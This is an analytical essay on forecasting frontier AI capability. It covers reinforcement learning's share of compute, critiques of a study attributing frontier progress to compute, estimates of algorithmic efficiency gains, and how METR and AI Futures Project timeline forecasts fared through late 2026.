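The low shares for Nvidia and Microsoft are also a poor guide to what it takes to advance the frontier. Both companies first trained their models on worked solutions, many of them written by other reasoning models. Those models' developers had already done the reinforcement learning that made the solutions possible.

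There are no comparable figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Scale AI supplies training data to several large developers. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at the company says more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is evidence of demand for reinforcement learning, but a supplier's mix of work doesn't show how its customers divide their compute.

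Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning's share of compute to rise quickly and then drive progress less. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on the total budget. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget, which Epoch AI estimated was growing roughly fourfold a year. An outsider who knew the current share could estimate how much room was left for faster growth.

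### Does it yield too little for its cost?

Toby Ord argued in late 2025 that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. According to AIgazine's *OpenAI's inference scaling surpasses reinforcement learning efficiency*, he calculated from OpenAI's AIME results that training compute had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gains from a much smaller increase in thinking. If that relationship holds, developers will soon be unable to afford further gains from training and will have to rely on longer thinking, which users pay for with every question.

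The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses multiples of compute and not absolute amounts. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* notes that the two axes on OpenAI's charts probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once but can't spend that on every answer.

Suppose that a hundredfold increase in training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. Suppose also that a developer has spent $1 million on training and that each answer costs one cent. The extra training costs $99 million, while the extra thinking adds nine cents to every answer, so training is cheaper if the model will give more than 1.1 billion answers. For the next improvement of the same size, training costs another $9.9 billion and thinking adds 90 cents per answer, so the break-even point rises to 11 billion answers.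 Ord's argument therefore gets stronger as spending grows, but OpenAI's charts don't show how much the company had spent.

Commenters on Ord's essay also objected that a company can use answers produced by long thinking to train its next model to reach the same answers with less thinking, so some of the compute spent running one model helps train the next. Comparisons between released models mix the effects of a new base model, new training and new test settings. Ord's method treats training and thinking as alternatives, although models learn to use long thinking well through reinforcement learning.

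The public experiments give another reason to doubt that Ord's ratio is a stable law. By altering the training recipe, Khatri and colleagues considerably changed both how fast performance improved and where it levelled off, and Scout needed only a sixth of the compute to match the smaller model. Ord's figure describes early OpenAI models on one mathematics exam. His broader point about rising compute requirements still holds, since both the log-linear law and the S-curve eventually require large multiples of compute for small gains. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising steadily in 2026, which is evidence against an early stall, although better pretraining may have helped.

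### Gains on one task may not transfer

A forecast for one set of problems is much more useful if training on them also improves other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved while the other got worse. Extrapolated curves were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their law only to problems similar to the training set, though scores on AIME rose too.

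Training can also make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose that before training, a model solves 40 problems on a 100-problem benchmark in 50% of attempts and the other 60 in 1% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 20.6%, but with 1,024 attempts per problem it would solve nearly all of them. After training, it solves the first 40 problems in 90% of attempts, 30 of the others still in 1%, and the last 30 never. Its pass@1 has risen to 36.3%, but its pass@1024 has fallen to 70%.

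Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics, but they found the opposite on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before training. There, mathematics training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. When they compared solutions to 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have tried some of those approaches if given more attempts, so this doesn't settle whether training creates new abilities or mostly makes rare ones common.

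### The quantities that stay private

The training tasks are probably the most important of these. Developers call them environments when they include something for the model to act on, such as a codebase or a copy of a banking website. SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence* reports that the three largest suppliers of environments and human data each have annual recurring revenue of at least $1 billion. The public experiments used a dataset of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Outsiders who don't know which tasks a developer has bought or built can't tell which abilities its training will improve.

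Developers also know the ceilings they have measured on those tasks and how much compute they spend on this stage. METR saw some of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data but couldn't publish the underlying figures. A single ceiling would be of limited use, because a developer that reaches it can add tasks, allow longer attempts or start from a better base model. A series of ceilings for successive models, measured on the same tasks, would show how much these changes help.

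Small open models are poor substitutes for frontier models because they can't learn from many of the tasks that matter at the frontier. In the method Khatri and colleagues used, the model learns by comparing 16 attempts at the same problem, and if all 16 fail, it learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases, compared with 3% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time. A frontier model may therefore improve quickly on a hard task while a small model doesn't improve at all, however good its training recipe.

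Long tasks widen this gap. In the main public experiments, each attempt at a mathematics problem used at most about 14,000 tokens, and software graded the answer immediately. An agent that works on a codebase for hours uses far more compute per attempt, so each GPU-hour provides fewer successes and failures to learn from. Khatri and colleagues list training on such tasks as future work, and no public curve yet shows whether their S-shape holds for them.

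## How large is the efficiency advantage that outsiders cannot see?

A closed developer may be only a few times as efficient as the best open developers, who match its released models within about half a year. But its advantage over the typical public models that researchers use to fit scaling laws could easily exceed tenfold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) concludes that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but it relies on compute figures that look far too high for two of the most important models.

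### What a hidden factor of ten does to a forecast

Anthropic calls an efficiency gain a compute multiplier. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown explained in the company's presentation to investors that a multiplier of 4 lets it train the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. A fourfold gain from better data and a 2.5-fold gain from a better architecture make a tenfold gain, provided they don't overlap.

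Suppose an outsider knows that a developer will train its next model with 10^26 FLOP, and uses a scaling law fitted to public models to predict that the model will score 50% on a benchmark. If the developer's methods are ten times as efficient as the public ones, the model will perform like a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a benchmark score (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), so the model would score 69%. If compute grows fourfold a year, a model this capable would also arrive about 20 months earlier than the outsider expected.

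An outsider who knew how much compute the developer's earlier models used could fit the scaling law to those models instead. A constant tenfold efficiency advantage would then cancel out, because it would affect the old and new models equally. Only a change in the advantage would distort the forecast, so an outsider needs to know how fast private methods are improving as well as how good they are now.

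Ranking by training compute alone can even put two models in the wrong order by capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

### The "secret sauce" study

The three MIT researchers collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They then fitted

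log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect is a company's steady advantage, its "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to one model. Dividing an effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives the efficiency gain. For example, the period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5. A developer in the first period, from late 2022 to autumn 2023, would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute for the same score.

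The same calculation gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors as if the slope were known exactly.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 times | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 61 times | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
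| Anthropic | 9 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | 0.6 to 8 |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose methods matter most here, the data are compatible with no advantage or with one of several hundredfold. The study's estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft are precise enough to show that developers differ. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. Even after the team adjusted for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

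Across all 809 models, compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects about 14%. The figure of 80% to 90% comes from a separate calculation on two models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The team attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Between the two, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% after correction for guessing, a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which should have added 2.9 by itself. Shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta should have added another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 scored well short of the regression's prediction.

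Away from the frontier, company methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP to 10^21.4. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold drop about equally to shared progress and company methods.

Part of that saving depends on compute already spent on a larger model. The small model at the end of the comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the imitation training alone. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly 300 times as much. A company that already owns the large model does save compute this way, but the method would not help it train the large model itself.

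### Where the closed models' compute figures come from

The study calculates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 16 closed models, the team took both counts from LifeArchitect.ai, which publishes outside estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are highly uncertain, but chose to use them rather than leave out the most important models.

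The estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27) for GPT-4.5 is hard to reconcile with the hardware of the time. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, very large for 2024, would have needed more than three years to do that much computation at 40% of its top speed. In four months it would have done about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate is probably at least ten times too high.

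The next table shows what happens to the comparison with Llama 2 70B if GPT-4.5 used less compute and the slope stays at 0.789.

| Assumed compute for GPT-4.5 | Log-odds gain from compute | Left for everything else | Implied efficiency relative to Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (the study's figure) | 2.92 | −0.38 | a third |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.13 | 0.41 | 3.3 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.66 | 0.88 | 13 times |

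If the study's figure is right, OpenAI in 2025 was only a third as efficient as Meta was in 2023. That could be true of one unusually inefficient model, but a simpler explanation is that the compute estimate is too high. Compute still accounts for most of the improvement in the second and third rows, so this correction weakens the study's main conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

The effect of overestimates on the regression depends on which figures are too high. If every OpenAI figure is too high by the same factor, the slope doesn't change, and the whole error goes into OpenAI's developer effect. If that factor were ten, OpenAI's advantage over small developers would be about 100 times, not 10. If only the figures for the newest and largest models are too high, the slope is too shallow. Correcting them would increase the estimated benefit of each tenfold increase in compute, and the regression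 would attribute more of the differences between models to compute.

The slope seems shallow for the largest models, at only 0.47 for the 61 largest from major developers. Dividing that group's period effect, 0.80, by its slope gives shared progress of about 51 times, compared with 7.5 for the full sample. Bad data could explain the shallow slope, but so could real diminishing returns on a test with a maximum score. Either way, the gap between 51 and 7.5 shows how sensitive the efficiency estimates are.

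The team repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and again found that compute was the main driver. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to which the study assigns 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches 6ND calculated with all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the study's figure.

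The difference reverses the result for this pair of models. With the study's compute figure and slope, extra compute accounts for 79% of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B, and V3 is about three times as efficient. With the lower figure, compute accounts for 25%, and V3 is about 55 times as efficient. The study's breakdown of this improvement is also unreliable, because its parts add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. Correcting the compute figures for every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset might change the slope, so the 25% is only an illustration. Still, the robustness check now gives little support to the claim that compute drives nearly all progress at the frontier.

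### McCandlish's statement about Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, and that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms. That limit is a fortieth of what the MIT study assumed for GPT-4.5, and about a quarter of the more plausible estimate for that model, 4 × 10^26. Anthropic's 2026 models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so if McCandlish is right, pretraining compute cannot be the main reason for the improvement.

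He has direct knowledge, and his statement fits other evidence. METR had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tenobrus, the METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says in a personal capacity that compute efficiency appears to be "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research. Anthropic had also said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

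A chart from Anthropic's investor presentation suggests the same trend, but its logarithmic axis has no numbers. It shows a "pretraining compute multiplier" for code rising from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who says he left Anthropic in September, reads the curve as faster than exponential and claims that the company could already retrain its Mythos model with a fraction of the original compute. According to a footnote, the points rest on internal approximations and are purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT called the chart literally devoid of content for that reason, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed the footnote as routine legal language. Infobae reports that Anthropic did not comment and that one outlet could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

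The same offering mentions that "compute efficiency" rose more than fourfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That figure is revenue per unit of compute, so it doesn't measure how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

McCandlish's statement is compatible with the view that compute drives the frontier. "Most models released" can include many small ones and leave out the strongest, and Mythos was reportedly larger than earlier Claude models. The total may also exclude compute that Anthropic used for failed runs, experiments, or larger models whose output it used as training data. As with Minitron, an efficient released model can depend on a compute-intensive one that is left out of the count. The MIT study covers an earlier period and includes no reasoning models. Compute could have driven most progress up to early 2025 and less of it afterwards.

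Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the compute used to train its best model each year, including compute for reinforcement learning and any teacher models. On present evidence, outside estimates of closed models' compute are probably too high, and regressions that rely on them probably underestimate the contribution of better methods. The size of that underestimate is unclear because it depends on whether the errors are uniform or concentrated in the largest models.

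Overestimating a developer's compute also leads outsiders to underestimate how much further it can scale. An outsider who believes that a developer has already used 10^27 FLOP will expect the next tenfold increase to be very expensive. If the developer actually used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it can still scale up 20-fold before it reaches 10^27.

### Why estimates of yearly progress range from 3 to 60

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques together as gains in compute efficiency, often called algorithmic progress. Published estimates of its rate differ widely, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

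*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from over 200 results between 2012 and 2023, that the compute a model needs to reach a given loss on standard texts halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year, with a wide range, but it concerns benchmark performance, which developers can also improve through later training and data that resembles the tests. The 7.5-fold shared progress in the MIT study equals about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of its first and last periods, and excludes any steady advantage held by one company.

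In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated how fast the compute needed to match a capability level falls after someone first reaches it. Across capability levels, the median reduction was 16-fold a year and the mean was nearly 60-fold, because a few levels with very fast drops pulled the mean up. Excluding some data points left the median unchanged but lowered the mean to 44-fold.

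| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | compute for a given loss | 9 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | about 3.5 times | compute for a given MMLU-Pro score | 12 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | about 6 times | compute for given benchmark performance | 36 times |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | least compute to match an existing capability | 256 times |
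| Catch-up, mean | nearly 60 times | the same | about 3,300 times |

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is achievable, can train on the outputs of stronger models, and can concentrate on the abilities the comparison measures. The first model to reach a given level is also often large and inefficient, which makes the later drop in compute look steeper. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages, so applying the catch-up rate to its next model would greatly overstate its progress.

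Missing data about closed models may inflate the catch-up rate too. Grok 3 appears in the analysis as the first model in its performance tier because xAI's compute is easier to estimate. According to the analysis, OpenAI's o1 reached that tier earlier and plausibly used less compute. Starting from o1 would shrink the compute savings of later models and lower the estimated catch-up rate. Secrecy about compute can therefore lead researchers to underestimate private efficiency in a regression and to overestimate the speed of public catch-up.

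For forecasting the frontier, efficiency gains of three to six times a year seem the best range for the period up to 2025. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, which is a reason to expect gains above that range at Anthropic now. Forecasters cannot estimate the new rate from public models. Patel and Han found a slower rate for public recipes and data, a little under twofold a year, but they measured it on tiny models.

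### Gains that grow with scale

A small experiment can badly underestimate a method whose benefit increases with compute. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^−0.10 under an old method and as C^−0.12 under a new one, and that the two are equal at some small compute budget. At x times that budget, the new method reaches a loss for which the old one would need x^1.2 times the budget, so the efficiency gain is x^0.2:

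| Compute relative to the small budget | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 million times | 40 times |

A researcher working at the small budget would see no difference and might abandon the better method.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that this mattered a great deal historically. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these explained less than a factor of ten. According to the literature, methods they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The combined factor of under 100 left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

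They then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage was far larger at frontier scale than in a small test. With that included, the team could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale, with small models improving much more slowly than the usual estimates suggest and large models getting most of their gains from a few changes.

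The transformer has been public since 2017, so it gives no closed developer an advantage today. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the other innovations made little difference to scaling, which is evidence against assuming that every unpublished method has a hidden benefit at scale. Some benefits shrink as models grow. Meta found that training on mathematics questions helped its 8-billion-parameter model but not its 405-billion-parameter one.

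Still, Gundlach's small experiments tested mostly old innovations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critical reply to an essay that relied on the paper, points out that the experiments covered six methods, including the AdamW optimizer and the cosine learning-rate schedule, while the field has produced more than 40. They did not cover the very sparse mixtures of experts in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or Muon, a newer optimizer that, according to the reply, gives a twofold gain by itself. Adding up such gains is risky because they may overlap, but the criticism is fair, since experiments on older methods cannot set an upper limit on what developers have gained from newer ones.

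The MIT "secret sauce" team looked for the same effect by letting the slope on compute change over time. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, as one would expect if newer methods worked better at scale, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Outsiders would hardly be able to detect a private method that worked better at scale, because only the companies with the largest budgets could observe its full benefit.

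### How long a private advantage lasts

Models with public weights provide another check on the size of this advantage, since a private method gives less of an edge once open developers can match its results. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that those companies are about six to seven months behind the US frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following closely lets them train on the outputs of US models, buy the same training environments for less, and adopt efficiency gains that US labs have already shown to work.

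Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

These figures allow a crude estimate of the leaders' advantage in methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a lag of 13.5 months corresponds to a gap of about 16-fold. Dividing that by a tenfold difference in hardware leaves an efficiency advantage of about 1.6-fold. With Epoch AI's sixfold annual rate of efficiency progress, the advantage is 3.6-fold. The actual lag of 6.5 months would instead imply that the followers are about two to two and a half times more efficient than the leaders, presumably because they benefit from the leaders' work.

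The estimate could easily be too low. Total spending is a poor measure of the compute in one training run, and followers may do better on benchmarks than in real work. The lag also covers only released models, and the newest methods may exist only in unreleased ones. If the leaders' effective compute now grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same lag in months means the old gap is squared, so 16-fold becomes more than 250-fold.

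A private method can stay secret long after the capability it produced has become common, because matching a model's performance doesn't reveal how its developer achieved it. But when an open developer publishes how much compute it used, outsiders learn that this amount is enough to get the same result. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 reached 73% on MMLU-Pro with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. From then on, a forecaster could reasonably assume that the leading closed labs could do at least as well with the same compute, but would need other evidence to estimate how much better they could do.

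## How far can forecasts of frontier capability rest on public scaling research?

Public scaling research can support a rough forecast of how far the loss of a frontier developer's models will fall in a year, but not of what the resulting model will be able to do. Even for loss, a worked example gives a range no narrower than the one from drawing a straight line on OpenAI's published chart. Forecasters have mostly extended trends in released models instead, and by late 2026 some of the best-known forecasters were relying heavily on evidence from inside Anthropic that the public can't check.

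### Two ways to forecast

A forecaster can predict a model's capability by estimating how much more compute a developer will use for it and how much more efficient the developer's methods will be, then multiplying the two to get the growth in effective compute. A scaling law converts that growth into a predicted loss, and a curve fitted to earlier models converts the loss into a benchmark score. Public research supplies the general shape of both curves, a plausible exponent and a range of efficiency gains. Only the developer knows how much compute it plans to use, how efficient its methods already are, and how much reinforcement learning will add. It can also estimate the irreducible loss of its own test text far better than outsiders can.

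The other way to forecast capability is to extend a trend in released models. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. METR gives models software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter version. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a similar series. A forecaster needs only scores and dates to extend these trends. Private data would still help, because developers have stronger models than the public can test.

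However, a trend can depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, someone extending the other three trends is partly forecasting what developers will train for.

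The AI Futures Project combines the two methods. Its model projects effective compute and estimates how much a company would need to build an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No scaling law gives that amount. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group first estimated it from METR's time horizons, but that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that growth. For example, an uplift of 1.5 leaves 0.5, so two doublings would bring the uplift to 3.

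### A worked forecast for one year ahead

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a developer's latest base model has a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code, as the mathematics model did, and that over the next year its training compute grows 5 times and its efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times. If the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power of −0.15, close to the Chinchilla value, the share that remains is

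15^(−0.15) ≈ 0.67

If efficiency instead grows 60-fold, effective compute grows 300-fold and about 43% of the reducible loss remains. Converting these shares into loss values requires guessing the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Loss after a year if efficiency grows 3 times | Loss after a year if efficiency grows 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
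| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Efficiency has the largest effect on the share that remains. With efficiency held at 3, the share falls only from 72% to 62% as compute growth rises from 3 to 8 times. With effective compute up 15 times, it falls from 76% to 58% as the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.20. For the loss itself, the unknown floor matters about as much as efficiency. A developer could narrow down the floor by releasing some old training runs, but it can't do the same for efficiency because it doesn't know what its researchers will discover next year.

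Followers catching up with an existing capability improve efficiency 60-fold a year, so that rate looks too high for a company at the frontier. But METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled makes a similar rate conceivable. If effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year, doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 225-fold growth (15²). With compute still growing 5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. That figure overstates the gain in pretraining, because some of Anthropic's progress came from reinforcement learning, but a forecaster still can't simply discard the right-hand column.

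Extending the trend in a straight line works about as well here as the formula. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, a loss of 0.76 would fall to 0.60 in a year. At the slower long-run rates, it would fall to between 0.70 and 0.72. The range of 0.60 to 0.72 is narrower than the table's. The formula's advantage is that it shows what a forecaster would need to find out to do better.

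The forecast loss also reveals little about ability. In five of the six cases, the model's loss would fall below the 0.68 to 0.70 window, where further transformative capabilities are expected according to OpenAI's post, which doesn't specify them. A trend forecast at least uses units that people can picture. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in early 2026. If horizons double every seven months, the best model of early 2027 should manage 13-hour tasks, and if they double every three and a half months, 43-hour tasks.

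### How earlier forecasts fared

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later revision, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points.

Lee's figures allow a simple test of the two rates. Opus 4.6 came out 14 months after o1. Starting from o1's 40 minutes, the seven-month trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, and the faster one predicts 10 hours 40 minutes. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the slower trend's prediction was clearly too low.

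That interval is also a problem for the faster trend, because 5 to 66 hours is almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress. The upper limit was hard to set because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

Expert forecasts have underestimated AI progress on some well-defined questions. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 2030 among AI specialists. AI reached gold-medal performance in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The institute later found that, on four AI benchmark questions from the tournament, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average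 probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. These forecasts were judgements, not extrapolations from scaling laws, so they are evidence against deferring to expert panels more than against using any formula.

The AI Futures Project erred in the opposite direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in February that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. The February figure weighted each category equally. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered that a worse measure. Predicting progress a third to a half too fast is respectable for such a detailed scenario, but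 the group chose the metrics and graded itself.

The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal. The journalist Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, reports that its December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, personally expected the automated coder in late 2029, and by April 2026 he had moved that to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give two reasons for the move. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on his judgement of how impressive Opus 4.6 was. Measured progress can therefore shift such a forecast less than a changed opinion about what an automated coder would need.

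No public method appears to have anticipated the bend in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Nobody outside the company had the earlier losses to extrapolate, and a fixed scaling law with steadily growing compute would have predicted a flattening curve. Outsiders who expected much larger data centres in 2026 were roughly right about the hardware but did not forecast that loss would fall several times faster. OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index rose steadily through the same period, so even a perfect forecast of the index would not have shown the bend.

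### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other source. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

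On 10 November, everyone in the group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They reached the new date in several ways.

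| Method | What it extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | simulated histories of AI progress | February 2027 |
| Research taste (skill at choosing worthwhile experiments) | the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capabilities index | index scores and estimates of uplift | July or December 2027 |
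| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI handles | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | self-reports of how much AI speeds up work | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. None of them uses a measured loss, and they rely on a small set of recent figures, many from Anthropic. These include METR's interpretation of evidence that isn't public and self-reports of a kind METR considers very weak.

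The earliest date also has a statistical weakness. To get it, the group kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times. Their model had given that speed-up a probability of less than 4%, which could mean that events took an unlikely course or that the model is wrong. Filtering the histories assumes that events took an unlikely course. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed, but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution then had to grow more slowly between May and November than in most of the histories they had kept.

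Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, the faster pace will last only as long as those inputs keep growing at the higher rate.

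OpenAI's losses came out after this forecast and did not influence it. Responding on 2 December, Larsen and colleagues called the acceleration remarkable and repeated that slowing AI development was urgent. They think existing base models may already be good enough, and forecasters who agree have little reason to change their dates whether loss keeps falling quickly or stalls. Mowshowitz took the losses as further evidence that progress was accelerating, while gw thought delayed work reaching OpenAI's models all at once was enough to explain them.

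### Benchmark trends and real research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that all these trends overstate what AI can do in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data on how often its AI completed real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. It extended and revised the series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon.

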